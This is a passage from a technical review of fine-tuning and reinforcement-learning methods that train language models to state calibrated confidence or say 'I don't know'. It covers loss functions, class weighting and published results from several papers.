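The most informative comparison is between Absolute and the two prefix methods, because all three use refusals for the same training questions and differ almost only in the prefixes on the rest. Yet the models trained with prefixes refused many more of the questions they could not answer. The gap was even larger on 1,000 questions asking who wrote particular scientific papers from 2023, whose answers the model could not have known. Absolute refused 34.2% of these, Confidence-Verb 79.9% and Confidence-Num 87.3%.

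Yang and colleagues attribute the improvement to the more detailed training signal, since the prefix distinguishes a question with an expected accuracy of 0.2 from one with 0.9. The form of the replies may also have contributed. Every reply with a prefix starts by stating the model's confidence, with refusal as the lowest level, whereas Absolute requires the model to switch between two unrelated kinds of opening.

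Multisample has the highest honesty score, but it also refuses more questions that the model could have answered, partly because of greedy decoding. On the dwarf question, a model that learns the training proportions assigns a probability of about 0.7 to refusing, so under greedy decoding it refuses every time. The model therefore answers only when its expected accuracy is above about one half, a much higher threshold than Absolute's one tenth. Raising Absolute's threshold also increased both prudence and over-conservativeness, so Multisample's lead may come partly from a stricter threshold rather than better recognition of what the model knows.

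Confidence-Verb kept almost all of the original accuracy. Yang and colleagues suggest this is because the extra text gives the model more computation before it answers, or because the prefix reduces the harm from training on facts it has only partly learned, but they did not test either explanation. In the five other models they tested, Confidence-Verb raised the honesty score to between 68 and 75, but its effect on accuracy varied. Accuracy fell by 1 to 1.5 points for the 7B and 70B versions of LLaMA2-Chat, 3.7 points for InternLM-Chat-7B and 7.6 points for Baichuan2-Chat-7B, and rose by 5.2 points for Qwen-Chat-7B.

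The tendency to refuse generalized poorly to multiple-choice questions. Confidence-Verb's prudence score on MMLU was only 2.6, and adding 284 MMLU questions to the training data raised it to 14.6.

None of these scores depends on what the prefix says, so a wrong answer after "I'm absolutely certain that" counts the same as a wrong answer after "I'm really not sure about this, but". Yang and colleagues say that the calibration of the prefixes is outside the scope of their work. Their results are evidence that training with prefixes improves refusals, but they don't measure whether answers were correct more often after a confident prefix than after a hesitant one.

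### Correct answers, typical answers and gold answers

For a known question, the model's usual answer is also the gold answer, so the choice of answer makes little difference. The reply can be "I'm certain: 1869." For an uncertain question, the options differ, as in the earlier example where a model answers the Suez question with 1869 six times and 1859 four times.

| What follows the marker | Target for the Suez question |
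|---|---|
| A correct sampled answer | "I'm not sure, but 1869" |
| Any sampled answer | "I'm not sure, but 1869" in six examples, and 1859 in four |
| A broader answer | "In the nineteenth century" |
| A refusal | "I don't know" |

The two prefix methods in *Alignment for Honesty* use the first option, so every hedged answer in their training data is correct. This doesn't teach the model that hedged answers are always correct, because the prefix comes before the answer and depends on the question's expected accuracy. However, the training also teaches the model to prefer 1869 over 1859. If the model learns this preference, its expected accuracy rises above 0.6 and the prefix becomes too cautious for that question.

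This effect may be small on new questions. Learning to prefer a particular answer to each training question doesn't help the model choose between two dates for a different event. Confidence-Verb was slightly less accurate than the untrained model on the TriviaQA test questions, so there is no sign that training on correct samples made it more accurate in general.

*Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* takes the second option. It adds hedges to the model's own samples without selecting the correct ones, and repeats this several times per question. This is meant to change how the model words its answers without changing the probability of each answer. The researchers avoid greedy answers because those would replace the model's mixture of answers with its single most likely one. They applied the method to Tülu3 8B and to OLMo models with 7 and 13 billion parameters.

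This keeps the hedge consistent with the model's behavior, but many training replies contain false statements. For the dwarf question, about seven in ten would name the wrong character. A developer who mainly wants accurate markers may accept this, but has a reason to use only the correct samples if better answers are also a goal.

An unknown question has no correct sample to use, so the developer can train the model to give a wrong answer with a strong hedge, to refuse, or to give the gold answer. Gold answers are true, but the model doesn't have the knowledge to produce them. Training on them rewards the model for writing a specific answer to a question it can't answer, so it is likely to make up an answer when it gets a new question of this kind.

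Yang and colleagues' "gold answers" model provides some evidence of this risk. About a quarter of its training questions had answers that the original model could hardly be expected to know. They tested it on 1,000 easy questions that the original model had generated and answered correctly. The original model's score was guaranteed to be 100%, because the questions it got wrong had been removed. The gold answers model scored 87.7%. With an added instruction that allows refusals, the original model scored 96.8%, and Absolute scored 95.9%. The gold answers model was about 8 or 9 points below these two scores, which is a fairer estimate of the damage.

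The MMLU results support the same conclusion. Adding the 284 MMLU questions, some of them unknown to the model, reduced the gold-answer model's accuracy from 49.3% to 43.4%. The unfamiliar facts may not be the only cause of the harm, because gold answers in these datasets are often short phrases that also differ in style from the model's own sentences.

R-Tuning's main version also trains the model on gold answers, but adds "I am unsure" to the answers for questions the model missed, so the model is still trained to write facts it got wrong before. Zhang and colleagues also describe a version that replaces the answer with an expression of uncertainty. *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025) uses R-Tuning in a similar way, with refusals such as "I don't know" as the targets for unknown questions. Results for "R-Tuning" can therefore come from models trained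 to give quite different replies.

### Giving a broader answer

A refusal discards whatever partial knowledge the model has. A hedge keeps the answer but doesn't show which part is doubtful. "Probably 17 November 1869" could mean that the model is unsure of the day, the month or the year. A broader answer leaves out the doubtful part.

Ellinger and Groh (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Adapt Answer Granularity to Their Confidence*, trained four open models to give less specific answers when they were less confident, using questions about the birth and death dates and places of well-known people. They sampled 20 answers per question and used the most specific value shared by at least 16 of them as the training target. If the samples gave different dates for Einstein's birth but at least 16 fell in 1879, the target was that he was born in 1879. If enough samples contained a usable date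 or place but no value reached 16, the target was "I don't know". For other kinds of questions, the target was the most specific correct answer that the model reliably ranked above wrong alternatives.

Their utility score gives −1 for a wrong answer, 0 for no answer and up to 1 for a correct one, depending on how precise it is. A date that narrows the event to a period of w years earns

log(1,000 / w) / log(365,000).

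A correct century scores 0.18, a decade 0.36, a year 0.54 and an exact day 1. For the Suez question, the answer 1869 has a 60% chance of being right, so its expected utility is 0.6 × 0.54 − 0.4 = −0.08, which is worse than refusing. Both sampled years are in the nineteenth century, so naming only the century scores 0.18. The year would be the better choice only if its chance of being right were above about 77%.

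However, the score doesn't account for hedges. A wrong year carries a penalty of 1 even if the reply begins with "I'm not sure, but". A reader who checks hedged answers would be harmed less by the mistake, so these answers may be better in practice than the score suggests.

The table gives the average utility, multiplied by 100. The "best fixed level" columns give the utility when the untrained model's answers are all cut to one level of detail, such as the year. Ellinger and Groh chose that level using the test results, which makes this baseline harder to beat.

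| Model | Dates, untrained | Dates, best fixed level | Dates, trained | Places, untrained | Places, best fixed level | Places, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFM2.5-1.2B | −73.5 | 3.4 | 3.5 | −34.1 | −7.8 | 9.5 |
| Ministral 3 3B | −23.8 | 15.0 | 29.6 | −12.0 | −4.0 | 4.8 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 20.0 | 29.3 | 37.5 | −19.3 | −7.8 | 12.5 |
| Gemma 4 31B | −2.6 | 29.9 | 15.5 | 19.2 | 19.2 | 16.5 |

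Training helped the three smaller models on both dates and places, and they did better than the best fixed level, though LFM's advantage on dates was negligible. Gemma improved on dates but would have done better by always giving only the year, and it became slightly worse on places.

Gemma also lost useful refusals on types of questions that were not in the training data, such as who wrote a given book. Its accuracy rose from 25% to 36%, but it gave wrong answers to many questions it had previously refused. Ellinger and Groh compared its responses before and after training, ranking a correct answer above a refusal and a refusal above a wrong answer. The untrained version won 1,103 comparisons, 916 of them because it refused a question that the trained version answered wrongly.

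The value the samples share can be wrong, as with other labels based on agreement. All 20 of Gemma's samples gave 1898 as the chemist Harold Urey's birth year, and the trained model repeated it, but he was born in 1893.

These models don't write a confidence prefix. Ellinger and Groh suggest, as future work, combining a prefix with the level of detail. The level of detail would convey how much the model can say, and the prefix would convey how likely the answer is to be right. The developer would then need a new confidence estimate for each level of detail, because a model that is right 60% of the time about the year may nearly always be right about the century.

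### Numbers, phrases or special tokens

*Alignment for Honesty* directly compares numbers with phrases. Their honesty scores were nearly the same on TriviaQA, and phrases were 1.2 points ahead on Non-AmbigQA. Phrases also gave higher accuracy, by 3.5 and 2.5 points respectively. This doesn't prove that percentages harm accuracy, because the numeric prefix is also much longer and ends with a general remark before the answer starts as a new sentence.

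Lin and colleagues measured calibration and likewise found that GPT-3 did about equally well with words and numbers. Words such as "lowest" worked slightly less well than meaningless names for the same five levels, possibly because the new examples have to overcome the uses of familiar words that the model learned in earlier training.

Numbers are easier for software to use. *ConfTuner* (2025), for example, prompts the model to revise its answer if the stated confidence is below 50%. But numbers can also suggest more precision than the model has learned. Lin and colleagues suspected that their model would write a percentage such as 96% only if that exact number had appeared in its training data. Labels estimated from ten samples are too rough for such fine distinctions, so a scale with a few levels suits them better.

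*ConfTuner* includes training prompts with scales of 0% to 100% and 0 to 9, and a test prompt that asks for low, medium or high confidence. Testing on a different scale can show whether the model has learned something about its own accuracy or only when to write particular numbers.

Phrases are easier for people to read, but the wording can vary. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) divides confidence into five bands, each 0.2 wide, to build its fine-tuning data. One reply from the trained model begins with a confidence prefix, "I have some uncertainty, but I think", while another only has "likely" in the middle of the sentence. Fixed templates like those of Confidence-Verb are safer than free wording if a developer wants the confidence marker to come before the answer every time.

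Fixed phrases also make the model's probabilities harder to read. Four of the five Confidence-Verb phrases begin with "I'm", so the first word reveals little about which level the model will choose. To get the probability of a phrase, software has to multiply the probabilities of all its tokens. If each level has its own special token, software can read the probability of every level in one step, before the model writes anything else. It can then show the reader a phrase, a number or a color.

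A new special token has no meaning before training. This avoids interference from ordinary usage, but the model can't draw on what it already learned about words such as "certain" and "unsure". BlenderBot learned to follow its new tokens reliably. Human annotators judged 96% of its HI replies to be confident and about 99% of its DK and LO replies to be not confident. But in BlenderBot the token was an instruction in the input. A model that writes the token itself also has to predict which level fits the question, which the BlenderBot results don't test.

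## How does the loss give the marker its meaning?

Target replies show the model what to write, and the loss determines how much each token of a reply counts in training. A marker such as "I'm certain" becomes a statement about the model's own accuracy through the questions it follows in the training data and the penalty for writing a different marker.

### One loss for the marker and the answer

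SFT usually minimizes the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative log of the probability that the model gives to a target token, averaged over the reply. Suppose a reply has 5 marker tokens followed by 45 answer tokens. The average then splits into two terms:

L = 5/50 × L(marker) + 45/50 × L(answer)

L(marker) and L(answer) are the average losses within each part, so the marker has only a tenth of the weight. With fixed phrases, most of the marker's tokens carry little information. "I'm certain" and "I'm not sure, but" both start with "I'm", and once the model has written "not", the rest of the phrase is almost fully predictable. The choice between them therefore depends on about one token in 50.

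A developer can average the two parts separately and choose the balance:

L = λ × L(marker) + (1 − λ) × L(answer)

With λ = 0.5, each marker token counts nine times as much in the loss as each answer token. If the model can fit both the markers and the answers, λ doesn't change which marker probabilities give the lowest loss. It changes how quickly the model learns them and, when the model can't fit both well, which one it fits worse.

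That competition matters because the marker and the answer depend on the same model weights, so training on confidence can also change the answers. *Just how sure are you?* (2026) therefore adds a loss term to protect the answers in a system that answers questions about medical images. Three other terms train the confidence token. The protective term applies only to the answer tokens. It uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, to keep the answers close to those the model gave before.

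A developer can also use a loss mask to give some tokens no weight in the loss. The model still reads the masked tokens, but it doesn't learn to write them. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) masks a special token throughout training so that the model learns to respond to the token without learning to produce it. A confidence prefix has to stay unmasked so that the model learns to write it. If a developer masked the prefix, it would become an instruction that someone else has to supply, like BlenderBot's control tokens.

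How much of the reply a mask covers also matters. *Do I Really Know?* (2026) trains models on replies that answer, check the answer and answer again, and some of these stages contain false statements. Its "minimal" mask removes only the false stages from the loss. Its "span" mask removes everything from the start of the reply through the last false stage. If the reply began with a confidence prefix, a span mask would remove the prefix from the loss whenever the answer was wrong, so the model would never be trained to give a warning before a mistake.

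### A different loss for each class

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to give each class of question (known, uncertain and unknown) both its own opening marker and its own loss. The design below combines parts that researchers have tried in other settings.

| Class | Marker tokens | Answer tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Known | in the loss | in the loss |
| Uncertain | in the loss, with a hard or soft target | in the loss when the answer is correct |
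| Unknown | in the loss | masked, or replaced with a refusal |

For known questions, the model trains on an answer it already gives, which shouldn't teach it to make things up. But *Towards Objective Fine-tuning* found that training on data that matches what a model already knows makes it overconfident, while training on new knowledge improves its calibration. The paper's remedy, CogCalib, uses different training strategies depending on what the model already knows.

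If the marker and the answer share one loss, training on questions the model doesn't know can teach it wrong answers along with the marker. *Uncertainty Distillation* (2025), which adds one of five confidence levels to a model's own answers, notes that including wrong answers may help the model state its confidence but may also make its answers less accurate. Masking the wrong answers out of the loss lets the model learn the marker without learning those answers.

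For a confidence prefix, masking the whole answer has the same effect as ending the training example right after the marker, since later tokens can't affect the prediction of earlier ones. The mask also has to cover the token that ends the reply, or the model will learn to stop after the marker. At test time, the model follows the marker with whatever answer its other training makes likely. If the developer puts a refusal after the marker instead, the model learns to withhold that answer.

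Uncertain questions can have a hard target, which is a single marker, or a soft target, which divides the probability among several. Suppose a model has only two markers, "certain" and "doubtful", and an expected accuracy of 0.6 on the Suez question. A soft target could give 0.6 to "certain" and 0.4 to "doubtful":

L(marker) = −0.6 log p(certain) − 0.4 log p(doubtful)

This loss is lowest when the model learns exactly those probabilities. Ten training examples, six with "certain" and four with "doubtful", would have the same effect. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* uses such repetition, so SFT minimizes the KL divergence between the distribution of hedged answers in the training data and the model's distribution.

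Under greedy decoding, the model with two markers would write "certain" before every answer to the Suez question, even though 40% of its sampled answers are wrong. Soft targets over two markers are therefore useful mainly when software reads the markers' probabilities. A reader who sees only the words needs a third marker for the middle range of confidence.

*Out of Sight, Not Out of Clues* (2026) comes closest to a three-way design. It sorts questions about videos into answerable, guessable and unanswerable, and the model can give a definite answer, a guess with a word such as "probably", or a refusal. After training to guess, 69.8% of Qwen3-VL-8B's guesses were correct, and the share of its refusals that were for unanswerable questions rose from 69.7% to 79.1%. After training focused on refusals, the same model made no guesses. Only 55.7% of its refusals were for unanswerable questions,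 because it also refused the guessable questions and many answerable ones. This suggests that a model trained without a middle option may learn to refuse questions on which it has partial evidence.

Another option is to define the three classes outside the language model. *Deep Learning-based Method for Expressing Knowledge Boundary of Black-Box LLM* (2026) trains a separate model to predict confidence, then divides its scores into "Know", "Sciolism" (superficial knowledge) and "Unknow". Its loss includes a penalty that makes predictions near 0 or 1 more conservative. This works when a developer can't train the language model, but the language model doesn't learn to write a marker.

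### What cross-entropy teaches, and how class weights distort it

A model can't tell every question apart, so it has to assign marker probabilities that suit groups of similar questions. Let πₖ be the share of a group that belongs to class k, and pₖ the probability that the model gives to that class's marker. The average cross-entropy over the group is:

−Σ πₖ log pₖ
= −Σ πₖ log πₖ + Σ πₖ log(πₖ / pₖ)

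Only the last sum depends on the model's probabilities. It is the KL divergence between the true shares and the model's probabilities, which is zero when pₖ = πₖ for every class and positive otherwise. The loss is therefore lowest when the model's probabilities equal the true shares.

Class weights change this result. If a developer multiplies the loss for class k by wₖ, the average loss becomes −Σ wₖπₖ log pₖ. Dividing the products wₖπₖ by their total turns them into probabilities, and the same derivation shows that the model should learn these instead of πₖ. Suppose the developer gives unknown questions a weight of 8 because they are rare:

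| Class | True probability | Weight | Product | Learned probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.35 |
| Uncertain | 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.18 |
| Unknown | 0.1 | 8 | 0.8 | 0.47 |

Greedy decoding would switch from the "known" marker to the "unknown" one. If the model answers 97% of known questions correctly, 50% of uncertain ones and 3% of unknown ones, its accuracy on this group is about 74%, yet the weighted model would output the "unknown" marker for every question in the group.

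Repeating the unknown questions eight times in the training data has the same effect as the weight. Removing borderline questions also changes the class shares and therefore the probabilities the model learns. If software can read the marker probabilities, a developer can undo a known weight by dividing each probability by its weight and rescaling the results to add up to 1. In this example, that restores 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. A reader who sees only the most probable marker can't make this correction.

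Reply length can accidentally weight some questions more than others. Some training code averages the loss within each reply before averaging across replies. The token that decides the marker then has a weight of 1/50 in a 50-token reply but 1/5 in a five-token refusal, so the marker counts ten times as much on unknown questions. Averaging over all the tokens in a batch avoids this, as does a separate loss term for the marker.

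Even without weights, greedy decoding in the example would place the "known" marker before answers that are right 74% of the time, so the marker doesn't mean that an answer is almost certainly correct. Cross-entropy also treats the classes as unordered. When the correct marker is "known", the loss depends only on that marker's probability, so it is the same whether the remaining probability goes to "uncertain" or "unknown".

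### ConfTuner's tokenized Brier score

*ConfTuner* uses a loss in which the distance between markers matters. Each training example goes through four steps:

1. The model answers a question and then writes "Confidence:".
2. Software reads the probability qᵢ of each possible confidence token and rescales these probabilities to add up to 1. The tokens are the numbers from 0 to 100 or from 0 to 9, and token i stands for a confidence of cᵢ between 0 and 1.
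3. A grader sets y to 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong.
4. Training reduces the tokenized Brier score, Σ qᵢ(y − cᵢ)².

The loss is the average Brier penalty the model would get if it sampled its confidence token from its own probabilities, qᵢ, and it rewards accurate confidence. If the true probability of a correct answer is η, token i, which states confidence cᵢ, has an expected penalty of (cᵢ − η)² + η(1 − η). The expected loss is the average of these penalties weighted by qᵢ. An average can't be lower than the smallest value in it, so the loss is lowest when the model puts all its probability on the token whose confidence is closest to η.

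For three markers and a true probability of 0.6, the penalties above the unavoidable η(1 − η) are:

| Value of the marker | Excess penalty |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 0.25 |

When the true probability is 0.6, the model should put all its probability on the middle marker, 0.5. Writing 0.9 25% of the time and 0.5 the other 75% gives an average confidence of 0.6, but the excess penalty is 0.03, three times that of always writing 0.5. Cross-entropy on class labels trains the model to spread probability in proportion to the classes, while the tokenized Brier score trains it to choose one marker. After ideal training, the model expresses its confidence through the number it writes, and the probability of writing that number adds almost no information. The scale limits the precision of the stated confidence, because the middle marker is the best choice for every true probability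 from 0.3 to 0.7.

The method needs only one graded answer per question, because the noise in single outcomes averages out over similar questions. ConfTuner used 2,000 answers for training, while two earlier methods for fine-tuning stated confidence, LACIE and SaySelf, used 100,000 and 9 million. So few may be enough because the model already contains much of the information. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) found evidence, in experiments with reward-based training, that pretrained models already contain a confidence signal, which training makes them express more selectively in words.

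Training used HotpotQA, a dataset of questions that often require several reasoning steps. The table shows average results on its test questions and four other question sets.

| Model | ECE before | ECE after | AUROC before | AUROC after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.277 | 0.108 | 0.59 | 0.67 | 59.8% | 57.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.378 | 0.287 | 0.62 | 0.69 | 56.7% | 56.1% |
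| Ministral-8B-Instruct | 0.439 | 0.188 | 0.52 | 0.68 | 53.9% | 53.3% |

Calibration and discrimination improved for all three models, but accuracy fell slightly. The largest drops were on StrategyQA, at 3 to 6 points. Qwen remained badly overconfident even on HotpotQA, where its ECE fell only from 0.63 to 0.42. Its average stated confidence there was still around 0.7, although 29% of its answers were correct.

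The proof describes the lowest possible loss, and training may not reach it. *Just how sure are you?* reports that its model's confidence collapsed toward extreme values under a Brier loss, even when the target was expected accuracy. The researchers added an "anchor" loss to prevent this.

ConfTuner's loss also compares the confidence tokens only with one another, so it doesn't train the model to write one. This may explain why the Llama model sometimes left out its confidence or repeated itself after training. Adding the ordinary SFT loss helped Llama, reducing its ECE on HotpotQA from 0.072 to 0.041 and raising its AUROC from 0.70 to 0.74. But it hurt Ministral, raising ECE from 0.103 to 0.180 and lowering AUROC from 0.79 to 0.73.

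The researchers achieved much of the improvement without changing the language model. They trained only one added layer, which takes Llama's final hidden state as input and was initialized from the model's own token embeddings. Its average ECE was 0.131 and its AUROC 0.66, close to ConfTuner's 0.108 and 0.67. A developer who needs a confidence score for software and wants the answers to stay the same might prefer such a layer, although the model wouldn't learn to express its confidence itself.

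ConfTuner trains a model to state its confidence after the answer, but the same formula can train a confidence prefix if η is the model's expected accuracy on the question. Finlay and colleagues argue that the target for a prefix needs to be the success rate over several attempts, not the result of one. With a Brier loss, the same confidence minimizes the expected loss for both targets, but the success rate is less noisy, which can matter a lot when training data is limited.

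### Weighting each reply by what the model knows

*What Models Know, How Well They Know It* (2026) changes how much the model learns from each question. For every training question, the researchers sample five answers from Llama 3.2-3B, with a different set of three solved examples each time, and a larger model grades them. The share of correct answers is the knowledge score, KS. The weight of the whole reply is:

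w = (5 × KS + 1) / 6

A question has a weight of 1 if all five sampled answers are correct, 0.5 if two are, and 1/6 if none are. The target is always the gold answer, followed by a special "I don't know" token, IDK, if none of the samples is correct. Adding the token after the answer worked better than replacing the answer with it.

The low weight reduces the harm from training on unfamiliar facts, but it also applies to the IDK token. Suppose half of a group of similar questions have a knowledge score of 0 and half have a score of 1. The model should then learn to write IDK with a probability of only 1/7, or 14%. Under greedy decoding, it would write IDK only if more than 86% of the group scored 0.

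The results fit this analysis. The researchers compared their method with R-Tuning, which weights every question equally and, in their version, adds the same IDK token. The last column below is calculated from the published accuracy and error rates.

| Question set and method | Accuracy | Correct answers marked IDK | IDK marks on wrong answers | Wrong answers marked IDK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval, R-Tuning | 30.3% | 50% | 80% | 90% |
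| HaluEval, weighted | 29.8% | 11% | 92% | 56% |
| MedQA, R-Tuning | 19.7% | 75% | 83% | 90% |
| MedQA, weighted | 18.5% | 22% | 91% | 51% |
| SciQ, R-Tuning | 64.6% | 44% | 48% | 74% |
| SciQ, weighted | 62.6% | 4% | 78% | 22% |

The weighted model raises far fewer false alarms but misses many more errors. On SciQ, a set of science questions, it gives no warning on 78% of its wrong answers. Part of the difference arises because the low weight and the rule that all five samples must be wrong both make the threshold for writing IDK stricter.

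Subtracting the share of correct answers marked IDK from the share of wrong answers marked IDK gives a rough measure of how well each method separates right answers from wrong ones. At the thresholds tested, the weighted method has the larger difference on HaluEval (45 points to 39) and on the medical questions in MedQA (29 to 14), but the smaller one on SciQ (19 to 29). The weighted method does better on all three sets by the paper's own summary score, which gives a lot of credit for leaving correct answers unmarked.

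The weighted method reduced accuracy by 0.1 to 1.9 points compared with ordinary SFT. The knowledge score has six levels, but the reader sees only whether IDK is present. The training target omits IDK whether the model gets a question right once in five attempts or every time.

### Moving probability to an IDK token

IDK-Tuning (2024) adds an [IDK] token that competes with the words of the answer. When the model's prediction is wrong, the training target moves some of the probability from the correct token to [IDK]. If the share moved is λ, the loss for that position is:

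−(1 − λ) log p(correct token) − λ log p([IDK])

The loss is lowest when the model gives [IDK] a probability of λ, by the same derivation as for soft targets. This can make [IDK] the model's top choice even when λ is well below one half. Suppose λ is 0.3 and a group of similar questions asks for names that the model doesn't know. The remaining 0.7 is divided among many names, so [IDK] may be the most probable single token.

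This approach needs no sampled answers or separate class labels, because the model's own prediction during training determines where the probability goes. But it measures correctness token by token. In SEAL, a related method described in *What Models Know, How Well They Know It*, the target moves probability to the refusal token whenever the model's most probable token differs from the one in the gold answer. If the gold answer is "Ferdinand de Lesseps" and the model would start with "Lesseps", the model learns to express doubt about an answer it knows.

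The token can also appear at any point in a reply. It works as a confidence prefix only when it comes first, and then it stands for doubt about the next word, which may be as trivial as "The". In tests on several models, those trained with IDK-Tuning expressed uncertainty where they had previously made mistakes, but lost a little stored knowledge. *What Models Know, How Well They Know It* argues that these token-by-token decisions create an inherent tradeoff between accuracy and refusal.

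### Self-REF: learning the marker without the wrong answer

Chuang, Sarma and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Route LLMs with Confidence Tokens*, use a mask to train on wrong answers without teaching the model to repeat them. Their method, Self-REF, works as follows:

1. The model answers every training question once.
2. Software adds a "confident" token after each correct answer and an "unconfident" token after each wrong one. Both are new special tokens.
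3. SFT trains the model on these replies, with the wrong answers masked.
4. On new questions, the confidence score is the probability of the confident token divided by the combined probability of the two tokens.

The loss therefore covers only the correct answers, the confident token after a correct answer, and the unconfident token after a wrong one. Unlike in R-Tuning, wrong answers stay in the text that the model reads, so it can learn which answers should get the unconfident token. When Chuang and colleagues removed the mask, routing accuracy on OpenbookQA, a set of science questions, fell for both models they tested, Llama3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct.

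Routing means sending a question to a larger model, Llama3-70B-Instruct, when the confidence of the smaller one, Llama3-8B-Instruct, is low. The table shows the share of questions the smaller model had to route for the combined system to match the larger model's accuracy. A lower share is better because the larger model takes more compute to run.

| Question set | Self-REF | Token probabilities after fine-tuning | Confidence stated when prompted |
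|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 39% | 90% | 100% |
| OpenbookQA | 49% | 70% | 75% |
| GSM8K | 65% | 70% | 92% |
| MedQA | 40% | 80% | 100% |

On MMLU, the system with Self-REF took half as long per token as the larger model alone. Mistral-7B-Instruct had to send more questions to the larger model, between 70% and 75% on three sets. For OpenbookQA, the paper gives both 40% and 50%. The larger model had no training on these tasks, so it was easier to match than a fine-tuned model would have been. That doesn't explain Self-REF's advantage over token probabilities, because those also came from a fine-tuned small model.

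Chuang and colleagues also tested whether the tokens could identify questions with no correct answer. They removed the correct option from half of the questions in two multiple-choice sets. Self-REF detected the altered questions better than the other methods, even though its training data contained no such questions.

Good routing didn't require good calibration. On MMLU, Mistral's confidence was less well calibrated with Self-REF than with the fine-tuned token probabilities (an ECE of 0.369 compared with 0.173), but Self-REF still needed to route fewer questions (70% instead of 95%). Routing depends on how well the confidence scores separate correct answers from incorrect ones, and their actual values matter only for setting the threshold.

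One of Self-REF's settings can distort those numbers in the same way as class weights. Developers can keep only a share α of the wrong answers in the training data. If a group of similar answers has a true accuracy of q, the confidence score with the lowest loss is then:

q / (q + α(1 − q))

For q = 0.6 and α = 0.5, the score is 0.75. The formula preserves the order of the scores, so it doesn't affect routing by rank. But before showing the score to readers, a developer has to correct it or measure its accuracy on held-out questions.

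## Can reinforcement learning train the marker and the answer together?

Supervised training uses labels that a developer computes once, so they go out of date as the model changes. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model keeps writing new replies during training, and a reward scores each one. The replies that train the answer also show how often the model currently gets the question right. If its success rate on the Suez question rises from 0.6 to 0.8, the target for its confidence rises too. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) hypothesize in *Beyond Binary Rewards* that adapting to this moving target makes the learned confidence generalize better.

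RL on the answers alone does little to calibrate a model's confidence. Developers usually give a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, so the model gets the same reward for a lucky guess as for an answer it knows, and nothing for either a refusal or a mistake. In *Confidence Before Answering*, Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct this way on math problems, and its ECE on math fell only from 0.52 to 0.46.

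### How GRPO works

Most of the work on confidence uses group-relative policy optimization (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024. For each question, training goes through these steps:

1. Sample a group of G replies from the current model.
2. Give each reply a reward r.
3. Calculate each reply's advantage, which is how far its reward lies above or below the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation: A = (r − mean) / SD.
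4. Raise the probability of every token in replies with a positive advantage, and lower it in replies with a negative one.
5. Limit how far a single update can move any token's probability, then sample new replies from the updated model.

Dividing by the standard deviation makes the method less sensitive to the scale of the rewards, as *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) notes. It also magnifies small differences between rewards. If all the rewards in a group are identical, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question.

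### CoCA's separate rewards for confidence and answer

Li and colleagues' method, CoCA (Co-optimized Confidence and Answers), trains a confidence prefix. The model writes a number s between 0 and 1 inside a pair of tags, then its reasoning and its answer. Each reply gets two rewards:

- The answer reward is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong.
- The confidence reward is −(s − p̂)², where p̂ is the share of correct answers in the group.

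With a segmented reward, GRPO computes two advantages. The advantage from the confidence reward applies only to the confidence tokens, and the advantage from the answer reward applies only to the tokens after them.

Suppose the model writes eight replies to a question and five are correct, so p̂ is 0.625. A stated confidence of 0.9 earns −0.076, 0.6 earns −0.001 and 0.2 earns −0.181. The advantages are:

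| Stated confidence | Answer | Replies | Confidence advantage | Answer advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | correct | 3 | −0.26 | +0.77 |
| 0.9 | wrong | 1 | −0.26 | −1.29 |
| 0.6 | correct | 1 | +1.05 | +0.77 |
| 0.6 | wrong | 2 | +1.05 | −1.29 |
| 0.2 | correct | 1 | −2.10 | +0.77 |

The model becomes more likely to write 0.6 before answering this question, even though two of the three replies that began with 0.6 were wrong. It also becomes less likely to write 0.2, even though the answer that followed was correct.

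The group rate is only an estimate of the true success rate p, but the noise doesn't change the best confidence. If the replies are independent and the prefix doesn't affect the answer, the expected penalty is

(s − p)² + p(1 − p)/G,

which is lowest at s = p. The confidence can also keep improving when the answers can't. If all eight answers are wrong, the answer advantages are zero, but the confidence reward still favors replies with lower numbers.

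CoCA's marker is a number, which a developer who wants three classes can convert to a phrase after training. For example, numbers above 0.9 could become "I'm certain", numbers below 0.1 "I don't know this, but my guess is", and the rest "I'm not sure, but". Alternatively, the model could be trained with the same reward to write one of three markers that stand for 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. As with ConfTuner's tokenized Brier score, the marker closest to the model's success rate would then earn the highest expected reward.

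### How well CoCA worked

Li and colleagues trained their models only on math problems, then tested them on math, code and factual questions. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The probe takes as input the question's hidden states from the model trained only for accuracy.

| Method | Math AUROC | Math ECE | Code AUROC | Code ECE | Factual AUROC | Factual ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
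| Untrained | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.57 | 0.22 | 0.63 | 0.58 |
| Accuracy-only RL | 0.63 | 0.46 | 0.55 | 0.23 | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| Accuracy-only RL with probe | 0.84 | 0.12 | 0.62 | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.21 |
| CoCA | 0.71 | 0.10 | 0.72 | 0.16 | 0.69 | 0.26 |

CoCA reduced ECE in all three areas and improved discrimination. The probe transferred badly to code, where its ECE was 0.71. The model solved 77% of the code problems, so overconfidence could account for at most 0.23 of that error. The rest must come from confidence that was far too low.

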